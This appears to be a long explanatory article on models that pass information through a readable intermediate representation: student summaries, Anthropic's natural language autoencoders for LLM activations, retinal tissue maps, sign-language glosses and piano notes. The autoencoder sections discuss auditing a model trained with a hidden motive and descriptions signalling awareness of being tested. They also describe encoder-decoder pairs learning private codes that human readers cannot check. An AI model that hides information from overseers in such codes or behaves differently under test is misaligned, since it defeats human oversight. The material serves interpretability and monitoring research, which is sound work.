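Accuracy is a poor guide on the real data because students answered about 68% of the Eedi questions and 85% of the XES3G5M questions correctly, so a model that always predicted "correct" would be about as accurate as most of the models in the table. By AUC, the bottleneck with a trained decoder beat all the baselines on Eedi and came third on XES3G5M. GPT-5 reached 0.87 on the simulated data without answers from any training students, whereas the older methods needed answers from many.

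Berthon and van der Schaar report that the bottleneck usually lowers accuracy by at most two points compared with a model that reads the full history. The AUC figures suggest a larger loss. The bottleneck raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on simulated students from 0.62 to 0.78 but lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.85. On Eedi, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With the full history, Gemma evidently ranked the questions well but set the threshold between "yes" and "no" badly, so the accuracy figures don't reflect the information lost in the summary.

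### What a teacher can read and add

One simulated student had mastered everything except division but had three misconceptions: it failed with negative numbers, failed whenever a 6 was involved, and forgot to carry when adding. NeuralCDM scored the student at 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. A trained encoder's summary listed failure at division, trouble with negative results, and difficulty multiplying by 6 or 7. This is more useful to a teacher than four scores, but the summary wrongly included 7 and omitted the forgotten carrying. It also listed subtraction as a weakness, when the misconceptions caused those errors. A decoder can still predict well from this description, because a student who fails with negative numbers gets many subtractions wrong.

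The reward therefore favours summaries that predict well, whether or not they give the right reason. Training a Gemma encoder on 800 simulated students raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.82 for students with three or more misconceptions, but did not significantly change the share of misconceptions that the summaries identified or the number they invented. GPT-5 judged this by comparing the summaries with the students' true descriptions, and no teachers took part.

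In another experiment, a reward for including the word "misconception" raised the share of summaries that contained it from under 80% to over 95%. This shows that people can influence what a summary covers, but a summary that invented a misconception would have earned the same reward.

A teacher can edit the summary, or add something the answers don't show. To simulate this, Berthon and van der Schaar removed all questions on one of the four skills from a student's history, then added a sentence to the summary stating whether the student had mastered that skill. Accuracy rose from 0.749 to 0.791. The added sentence was always true, as with the oracle for concept values, but a teacher's observation might be wrong.

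### Describing the inside of a language model

The AI company Anthropic uses text to describe a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model, which they call the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from that description. These correspond to the encoder and the decoder.

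As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the method starts with three copies of the same language model. The first copy, the target, stays unchanged and reads a text. At one token (a word or part of a word), the researchers take the activation h from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The encoder receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The decoder, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and computes an estimate of h. Training minimises

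L = average of ‖h − f(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error of always guessing the average activation. If V were 0.5 and L were 0.15, for example, the share would be 0.7.

The description is a bottleneck for the autoencoder but not for the target. The knee decoder depends on its ten findings, whereas the target never uses the descriptions of its activations. A description is therefore a claim about the target's computation, and it can be wrong without affecting anything the target does.

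The decoder can learn by ordinary regression, because the correct output is the activation. The encoder affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it needs reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the decoder's error falls.

Starting this training from plain copies of the target didn't work well, because the encoder had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The encoder learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the decoder learned the reverse. The warm start alone explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. A penalty kept the encoder's word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start.

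### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The descriptions have led researchers to facts they could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and even before anything in the question plausibly hinted at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

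They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator with access to the descriptions, but not the training data, discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions can contain information that the target cannot produce when prompted for it. They prompted Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period, using 32 different wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the writer's text. The encoder's only input was the activations,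 so they must have contained the information, but the encoder, rather than Qwen, may have inferred the answer from it.

Many specific details in the descriptions are false. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

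Readers can't check a claim about what the model believes by looking at the text, as they can with a claim about the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test such claims indirectly by comparing how often descriptions mentioned being tested. These mentions were more common in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld object that the activation might only encode that a prompt looks artificial. The activation would then change in the same way even if the model held no belief about being tested.

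Editing a description is a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They passed both versions through the decoder and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Opus 4.6's activation. This steered the model to the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

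In a second experiment, the target had been told that even numbers earn a reward, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description had captured one of the target's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, that the added difference works like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for what it contains. The weaker reading seems safer, particularly since the target's behaviour in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt.

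### From readable text to a private code

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or related to the activation's content. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the share of variance explained kept rising. The encoder and decoder had learned to pass information in a code that no person could read.

Readable text can also hide a code. An encoder might write "the text concerns a king" for one kind of activation and "the text is about a king" for another, though a person would read them as the same. To look for such signals, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes lowered the share of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the descriptions to be more coherent lowered the share much more, but it also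 removed contradictory claims and so lost information. The tests are good evidence that these networks don't rely much on exact wording or order. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code.

Paraphrasing can't reveal a code that uses words with the wrong meanings. Suppose an encoder writes "cats" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about cats. A decoder trained alongside it learns the swap and reconstructs the activations perfectly, while a human reader is wrong every time. Changing "cats" to "felines" doesn't expose the error, because the decoder can interpret both words as "dogs". This resembles the ambiguity between size and brightness in unlabelled codes.

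The risk is smaller for the student summaries because the decoder in most of those experiments was an ordinary language model that had never trained with the encoder. GPT-4o's summaries gave an accuracy of 0.81 with GPT-4o as the decoder, 0.82 with the smaller GPT-4o mini and 0.80 with Gemma 3 12B. Since three different models could use the same summaries, most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. In a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, the decoder keeps adapting to what the encoder writes, so only the starting point and the penalty for moving away from it keep the words tied to their usual meanings.

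The encoder can also copy the text that the target was reading. This helps the decoder, which is a language model and can recompute much of the activation from the same words, but it tells a person nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but it did not dominate the descriptions. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an encoder the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, it quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row, up from 2.8. A decoder that received only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64% of the variance, so a score in the range that Anthropic reports is possible without any description of the activation.

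### Starting from false summaries

In August 2026, researchers used Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, to test how much the result depends on the summaries used in the warm start. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The encoder learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space and gives the decoder no information about the activation. When they instead had the summaries express a love of Carthage in varying ways, that also almost disappeared.

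They then asked Claude to write summaries that were false but related to the text. Another Claude model judged the claims in the resulting descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

| Summaries in the warm start | Variance explained after all training | True claims after the warm start | True claims after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

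The two networks reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one produced true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the false descriptions, and it made the ordinary ones less accurate.

Part of the explanation may be that the false summaries still contained some information about the text. They usually quoted its last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the decoder could learn, as in the example of cats and dogs.

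A reader of the study suggested starting from the closing words of each text instead of from summaries. The researchers tried this with the last 64 tokens and again reached 67%. The encoder now wrote passages that imitated the original's style or theme, often with the right last word but the wrong details. The researchers call this a quick experiment and say they have limited confidence in it.

These results may not carry over fully to larger models. The descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were considerably more accurate, with 64% of claims about themes correct, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. But the autoencoder explained about 61% of the variance, less than either network in the table. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but a higher reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more accurate description.

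### Picking out an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld describe the underlying problem as one of identification. To reconstruct an activation, the decoder needs enough information to tell it apart from other activations. A false sentence can provide this information as well as a true one, just as "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

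In an experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, drawn from 40 conversations. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, it ranked the true description higher only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions thus contained plenty of information about which activation they belonged to, but very little that would help to tell whether a particular claim was true.

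To find false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims that were related to the text also helped the decoder more than unrelated ones did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users still treat the reconstruction score as the main test of a description, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in the training objective forces descriptions to be faithful.

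More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several measures of usefulness over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target had solved a mathematics problem and at indicating when a text was written, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the encoder replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the decoder.

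They also tried rewarding truth directly. A language model compared each description with the text and several likely continuations, and its rating was added to the encoder's reward. Over a full training run, this reduced the number of false claims but made the descriptions vague. For example, the incorrect description "UC Berkeley student organization presentation" became "Academic event or presentation announcement", which was correct but less informative. Using the additional reward only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy considerably with little increase in vagueness. However, the model could check only claims about the text. Claims about the target's inner state didn't affect the additional reward, so the method doesn't check the claims people most want these descriptions for.

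## Where have such designs been used, and how did they do?

The three systems in this section restrict the encoder to a fixed vocabulary, whereas free text lets an encoder mention almost anything. The vocabularies are types of eye tissue, written labels for signs, and musical notes, all of which people had developed before anyone built the networks. All three systems were research prototypes when their results appeared.

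### From eye scan to tissue map to referral

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) works somewhat like ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. It produces a three-dimensional image of the retina that shows details of about five thousandths of a millimetre. Eye clinics use these images to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London was making about 1,000 OCT scans a day when its ophthalmologist Pearse Keane proposed that the AI company DeepMind help build a system to read them (Jones, 2025, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*).

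*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that analyses retinal scans. Its encoder assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, covering normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid in the retina, and faults in the image. The decoder receives the resulting tissue map but not the scan. It recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only, and estimates the probabilities of ten diagnoses.

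The researchers chose classes that would distinguish all the diagnoses relevant to a referral. Ophthalmologists marked these classes by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, and a senior colleague checked their work. Marking 21 complete scans would have taken roughly the same effort but covered far fewer patients and diseases.

The researchers trained the two networks sequentially. Once the encoder was finished, they used it to convert 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients into maps, and trained the decoder on those maps. For these scans, they needed only the diagnosis and the correct referral, which they took from an automated search of the patients' notes and a review of the scans by eye specialists.

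The map is a hard code that assigns one class to each point, but it is much larger than the knee model's ten findings. The decoder receives about 4.5 million points, which describe the shape, size and position of each tissue. De Fauw and colleagues trained five encoders and five decoders and averaged the results of all 25 pairings. Where a scan is ambiguous, the five encoders may produce different maps, as several doctors might.

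### How the referrals compared with those of specialists

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 other patients. They established the correct referral from each patient's later records. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans.

The system recommended the wrong referral for 55 patients, or 5.5%. Of the eight people it was compared with, the best two, both specialists, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, which isn't a significant difference, and the other six did significantly worse. When all eight also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five came close to the system's accuracy, but three still did significantly worse. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral. When the researchers weighted each mistake by the harm it might cause, the system also had a better average score than any of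 the eight.

An end-to-end network, trained directly on the same 14,884 scans, also had an error rate of 5.5%. Requiring the tissue map therefore didn't measurably increase the error rate, although a small increase could have gone undetected, since any rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have counted as not significantly different. The hand-marked scans didn't make the referrals more accurate in this comparison either, so the case for the tissue map depends on what else people can do with it.

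De Fauw and colleagues built a viewer that lets clinicians inspect the map. It shows the thickness of ten tissue types as seen from the front of the eye, their volumes, and the probability of each diagnosis. Clinicians can also step through the slices and switch between the five encoders' maps. De Fauw and colleagues expect this to help most in difficult cases, which are common. Even with all the available information, the eight experts agreed on only 63.5% of the patients. They also expect it to let clinicians reject a recommendation when a poor image has produced an obviously wrong map.

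However, the eight experts worked from the scans without the maps, so the study doesn't show whether seeing a map improves a clinician's decisions. Correcting a map would probably also take longer than correcting a knee finding, because a wrongly marked region can extend over many slices.

### A new scanner

The tissue map was most clearly useful when De Fauw and colleagues switched to a scanner from another manufacturer, whose images have higher contrast. The original encoder mistook some unfamiliar structures for extra retinal layers, and almost half of the referrals were wrong. They then labeled 527 slices from 152 of the new scans and retrained the encoder on scans from both devices, leaving the decoder unchanged.

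| Scanner | Newly marked scans | New scans with referral labels | Referral error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 5.5% (55 of 997) |
| Second, original encoder | 0 | 0 | 46.6% (54 of 116) |
| Second, retrained encoder | 152 | 0 | 3.4% (4 of 116) |
| Third, original encoder | 0 | 0 | 16.4% (10 of 61) |
| Third, retrained encoder | 6 | 0 | 9.8% (6 of 61) |

This works because fluid in the retina has the same label in the map whichever scanner made the image. The decoder could reuse what it had learned from almost 15,000 scans, and only the encoder had to learn what fluid looks like on the new device. The failure before retraining was also visible, because the five encoders produced very different maps of the same scan.

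The fall from 5.5% to 3.4% doesn't mean the system worked better on the second scanner. With only 116 patients, the difference isn't significant, and these patients were probably easier to judge, since five specialists with access to their notes were wrong in only 1.7% to 3.4% of cases. De Fauw and colleagues don't report adapting the end-to-end network to the second scanner. Adapting it would have required new scans with referral labels, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

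### Did the system reach clinics?

When the results appeared in 2018, DeepMind wrote that someone would have to turn the research into a product, which would then need clinical trials and regulatory approval. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) describes an agreement that would let the hospital use an approved version free for five years at all its UK sites. The project moved to Google Health in 2019. According to a case study by IE CGC, DeepMind demonstrated a prototype that year that suggested a referral within 30 seconds.

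In February 2025, Keane told Jones that the algorithm was "still not in routine use", for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. Developers have to rewrite experimental code so that every line is reliable and documented, and they need evidence from several regions before regulators will approve the algorithm. Someone must also accept legal liability, provide customer support and find a way to charge for the product, and public hospitals aren't set up to do any of these.

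Regulation limits the advantage of a representation that doesn't depend on the scanner. He points out that if a company claims its software works with any OCT machine, regulators want evidence for every existing machine. Retraining the encoder may take only 152 marked scans, but the company still has to test the result on each device.

Keane's group has since developed RETFound, a general model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, which other researchers adapt to their own tasks. RETFound is a separate project, not a clinical version of the 2018 system. Keane said the few AI systems available to eye clinics mostly screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and some measure fluid in OCT scans.

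Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee strong evidence. AOP's *Review highlights shortcomings of AI tools approved by regulatory bodies* (2025) describes a study in which researchers at Moorfields and University College London reviewed 36 approved eye-care tools. They found that the amount of published evidence on clinical performance varied widely between tools, and that the makers disclosed little about the training data.

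### From signing to glosses to sentences

Linguists who study sign languages write each sign as a gloss, a spoken-language word with the same meaning. For a forecast of gentle wind in the south, the glosses might be SOUTH, WIND and GENTLE, in the order of the signs. In a translation system that uses glosses as its intermediate representation, the encoder turns a video of signing into a sequence of glosses, and the decoder turns the glosses into a sentence.

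Glosses omit much of what a signer expresses. *Sign Language Transformers* (Camgöz, Koller and colleagues, 2020) explains that signers also use their faces, mouths, heads, shoulders and torsos, often at the same time as their hands. They use direction and position in space to show how things relate to each other. A sequence of words can't record most of this, so two signed sentences with different meanings can have the same glosses.

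Glosses also take a lot of skilled work to produce. *Neural Sign Language Translation* (Camgoz, 2018) introduced PHOENIX14T, a collection of German weather forecasts with sign-language interpretation, which became the standard test. It contains more than 67,000 signs, and someone who understands German Sign Language has to gloss each one. Linguists don't agree on how to write sign languages down, so glosses from different projects may not be compatible.

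A training method called connectionist temporal classification spares annotators from marking when each sign begins and ends. The encoder predicts a gloss for every video frame. The method then adds up the probabilities of all gloss sequences that reduce to the correct one. For example, "SOUTH SOUTH WIND" and "SOUTH WIND WIND" both reduce to "SOUTH WIND".

### Results with and without glosses

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU-4, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human reference. Correct translations can score low. In one example from Camgöz and colleagues, the reference meant "in the south gentle wind" and the system's sentence meant "the wind blows gentle in the south". The two German sentences share no sequence longer than two words, so BLEU-4 for this sentence alone would be zero. Researchers therefore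 calculate the score over the whole test set, which partly evens out such cases.

The table shows results on the PHOENIX14T test set.

| System | Role of glosses | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation, 2018 | None | 9.58 |
| Recognised glosses, 2018 | Decoder's only input | 18.13 |
| True glosses, 2018 | Decoder's only input | 19.26 |
| Direct translation, 2020 | Only in earlier training of the image network | 20.17 |
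| Joint model, 2020 | Side task | 21.80 |
| Recognised glosses, 2020 | Decoder's only input | 22.45 |
| True glosses, 2020 | Decoder's only input | 24.54 |
| C²RL | None | 26.75 |
| SignThought, 2026 | None | 27.22 |
| SLT-GRPO, 2025 | None | 27.86 |
| CV-SLT | Uses glosses | 29.27 |

In 2018, translating the video into glosses and then into German almost doubled the score compared with translating it directly. Camgöz and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a video has far more frames than signs, about 14 to one in PHOENIX14T, so glosses give the decoder a much shorter sequence to translate. Second, and more important in their view, glosses help guide the system's learning, whereas the direct system had to learn the signs' meanings from the German sentences alone. Similarly, with TraNet, a prescribed intermediate representation let a network learn a task it otherwise failed to learn.

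By 2020 the advantage had shrunk from 8.6 points to 2.3, after Camgöz and colleagues replaced the older networks with transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of a sequence. But their direct system used an image network that had already learned to recognise signs, so gloss labels probably still contributed to its score.

These experiments also compared sequential and independent training. A decoder trained on the encoder's glosses scored 22.45, while one trained on the true glosses and then given the encoder's scored 21.59. The encoder made roughly one error for every four glosses. As with the knees, a decoder did somewhat better if its training included the encoder's typical mistakes.

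The joint model predicts glosses only as a side task, though the best version weights the gloss loss five times as heavily as the translation loss. The decoder receives the encoder's unlabeled activations, so the glosses are not a bottleneck. Camgöz and colleagues chose this design to use the information in the glosses without restricting the decoder to it.

None of these experiments tested what a person could do with the glosses. Someone who knows the sign language could in principle correct a misread sign and rerun the decoder, but Camgöz and colleagues evaluated their systems only with automatic scores and sample translations. In a 2022 review, *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, Müller, Jiang and colleagues found that research on translation from glosses lacked open discussion of the limitations of glosses and a common standard of evaluation.

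### Systems that do without glosses

GFSLT-VLP, a 2023 system, uses the German sentences that every translation dataset already contains as guidance. According to *Beyond BLEU* (2026), the system first learns to match videos with their sentences and to fill in missing words, then learns to translate. This serves some of the purpose of glosses without requiring extra labels.

Later systems scored higher. SLT-GRPO, from *RVLF* (2025), adds a training step that optimises whole sentences, and scored 27.86. SignThought, from *Think in Latent Thoughts* (2026), scored 27.22. Its intermediate stage between the video and the sentence consists of learned "latent thoughts" instead of words that a person chose. In one comparison, removing these along with several related components lowered its score from 27.49 to 25.30, which suggests that an intermediate stage can help translation even if nobody specifies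 its meaning.

These scores exceed both the 22.45 of the 2020 gloss pipeline and the 24.54 that the same decoder reached with true glosses. The score for true glosses was a bound only on what that decoder could do with glosses, though Camgoz had treated it in 2018 as an upper bound on translation. Newer decoders also produce better German, so a modern one might well score above 24.54 with true glosses.

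The best system that uses glosses, CV-SLT, is still ahead with 29.27. But this doesn't show that a gloss bottleneck is best, because *RVLF* also counts as "gloss-based" Camgöz and colleagues' joint model, whose decoder never receives the glosses. *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (2026) also concludes that systems without glosses score lower, though the gap has narrowed and these systems save a great deal of annotation.

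Differences of a point or so between papers mean little. *Beyond BLEU* reports that the published scores of the gloss-free systems it examined came from six different training and evaluation setups. *SONAR-SLT* (2025) adds that weather forecasts are such a narrow subject that a system can benefit from peculiarities of the dataset. *Think in Latent Thoughts* names C²RL as the strongest previous gloss-free system, although *RVLF* had reported a higher score four months earlier.

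The largest practical difference is on datasets that have no glosses, such as How2Sign and OpenASL, because nobody can train a gloss encoder on them without first annotating them. On How2Sign, SignThought scored 13.39, while the best earlier system compared in *Think in Latent Thoughts* scored 9.37. On OpenASL, the two scores were 19.55 and 13.21. Scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but these are much lower than the scores on weather forecasts, which suggests that translating everyday signing is still far from reliable.

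### From piano recording to notes and back

Hawthorne, Stasyuk and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Factorized Piano Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset*, use musical notes as the intermediate representation for piano recordings. They write the notes in MIDI, an existing format for electronic instruments. For each note, MIDI records the key, the start and end times, and how hard the player struck the key. It can also record the pedals.

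Their system has three networks. The encoder transcribes a recording into notes. A second network, the Music Transformer, learns which notes tend to follow each other and can compose new performances. The decoder turns notes into sound. In the usual notation for probabilities, the design is

P(audio) = average of P(audio | notes) over the notes that the Music Transformer might compose

The researchers trained the three networks separately, because notes are a hard code and the problem was too large for joint training.

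Hawthorne and colleagues built a dataset called MAESTRO from 172 hours of performances at the International Piano-e-Competition, containing 6.18 million notes. Pianists there play Yamaha Disklaviers, acoustic grand pianos that record every key strike, so nobody had to label the notes by hand, which would have taken an enormous amount of time. Separate equipment recorded the key strikes and the sound, so the researchers still had to align them. They automated most of this, to an accuracy of about three milliseconds, and repaired a few files by hand.

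### How accurate was the transcription?

The table gives the encoder's F1 scores, which penalize both wrong and missed notes. MAPS is an older collection with different pianos and recording conditions.

| What has to match | MAESTRO | MAPS | Best earlier score on MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and start of the note | 95.3% | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| Also the end of the note | 80.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| Also the force of the strike | 77.5% | 51.8% | 35.4% |

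On MAESTRO, 98% of the notes the encoder reported were right, and it found 93% of the notes played. It was much less accurate about when notes ended. The lower scores on MAPS show that accuracy depends partly on the recording conditions, as it did for the eye scans. Hawthorne and colleagues added random echo, noise and small pitch changes to the training recordings to prepare the encoder for other pianos. This raised the first MAPS score from 83.0% to 86.4% but slightly lowered the scores on MAESTRO.

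Errors about when a note ends affect the synthesised sound less than one might expect, because the decoder's input doesn't include note endings. Every four milliseconds, the decoder receives one number for each of the 88 keys, which is the force of the strike if a note starts at that moment and zero otherwise. It has to infer each note's length from the surrounding notes.

### Could listeners tell the difference?

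The decoder is a version of WaveNet, a network that generates sound one sample at a time. Unlike the DDSP synthesiser, it has no formula for harmonics and learns the sound of a piano entirely from recordings. Earlier WaveNets that were not given notes as input produced piano music that sounded realistic for a second or two, then became chaotic. With notes from the Music Transformer, Hawthorne and colleagues could generate about a minute of coherent music.

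The researchers couldn't judge the benefit of the notes from the training loss, which was 3.72 without them and 3.70 with them. During training, WaveNet predicts each sample from the real samples before it, and for a fraction of a second these are almost as informative as the notes. The researchers therefore played people pairs of 20-second clips and asked which sounded more like a recording of someone playing a real piano.

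Hawthorne and colleagues collected 640 ratings of five kinds of clip. Listeners' ratings did not differ significantly between real recordings and clips the decoder synthesised from the notes of real performances, whether the decoder was trained on the Disklavier's notes or on the encoder's transcriptions. They do not report the same result for music composed by the Music Transformer. A test with so few ratings could have missed a small difference, and the 20-second clips were too short to test whether a longer piece stays coherent.

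The second decoder matters because it was trained on notes that the encoder had transcribed, so the same approach should work for piano recordings that have no labels. Hawthorne and colleagues planned to try this, but their experiments used only MAESTRO recordings, and the encoder had been trained on most of those with their true notes.

WaveNet also reproduced sounds that the notes don't represent, such as the echo of the room, the pianist's breathing and the audience shuffling. Sometimes the sound of the piano changed in the middle of a clip, because the recordings came from different years and microphones. The researchers fixed this by giving the decoder the competition year as an extra input. Like the reverberation step in DDSP, the year is a named variable that people added after noticing what was missing.

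### What musicians can change

A musician can fix a wrong note, move it or change how hard the key is struck, and then have the decoder synthesise the music again. One could also keep the notes but use a decoder trained on another piano, or keep the decoder but use a different network to compose. This decoder would ignore changes to when a note ends or to the pedals, because it doesn't receive that information. Hawthorne and colleagues describe these uses as advantages of the design, but didn't study musicians using it.

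Other projects have continued to use the MAESTRO dataset. For example, *Music Representing Corpus Virtual* (2023) presents an open-source music generation library that lets users select the dataset's notes by composer, with each note's start time, pitch, force and length.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Tissue map | Glosses | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who already used it | Eye specialists | Linguists | Musicians and instrument makers |
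| Source of the labels | Specialists marked about three slices per scan | Annotators labelled every sign | The piano recorded them |
| Compared with an unconstrained model | Same referral error | Ahead in 2018 and 2020, since overtaken | Coherent for much longer in 2018 |
| Later use | Not routine by February 2025 | Still used in training, often not as a bottleneck | Dataset reused in research |

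Piano notes were already a working tool. The organisers of the piano competition let judges assess auditions remotely by playing a contestant's recorded key strikes on another Disklavier. If professionals can judge a performance this way, the notes probably omit little that matters. The tissue map was close to being a working tool too, since doctors already used measurements such as retinal thickness and fluid to follow a disease and to assess treatments in clinical trials. Glosses help linguists study signing, but neither interpreters nor deaf viewers use them to convey a complete message.

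This difference corresponds to the loss in accuracy. As the formula for that loss implies, a bottleneck loses little when the information it leaves out would add little to the prediction. The types and positions of tissue contain most of what a specialist needs for a referral, just as the ten knee findings contain most of what a radiologist needs for a grade. Glosses leave out facial expression and the use of space, and a better decoder cannot recover them.

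Cheap labels made it possible to train the encoder well and to extend the system to new conditions, as with the 152 scans from the second scanner. Sign-language researchers had to pay for a gloss for every sign, so their labelled datasets stayed small while collections without glosses grew. The German or English sentences were available anyway, and researchers learned to get from them much of the guidance that glosses had provided.

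End-to-end systems clearly overtook bottleneck systems only in sign-language translation, where the intermediate representation was incomplete and expensive to produce. For the retina, the two approaches performed equally well from the start. The piano comparison dates from 2018 and is weak evidence of how newer audio generators would do without notes. The retinal system had a familiar representation, affordable labels and no measurable loss of accuracy, but according to Keane, regulation, liability and the lack of a business model kept it out of routine care.
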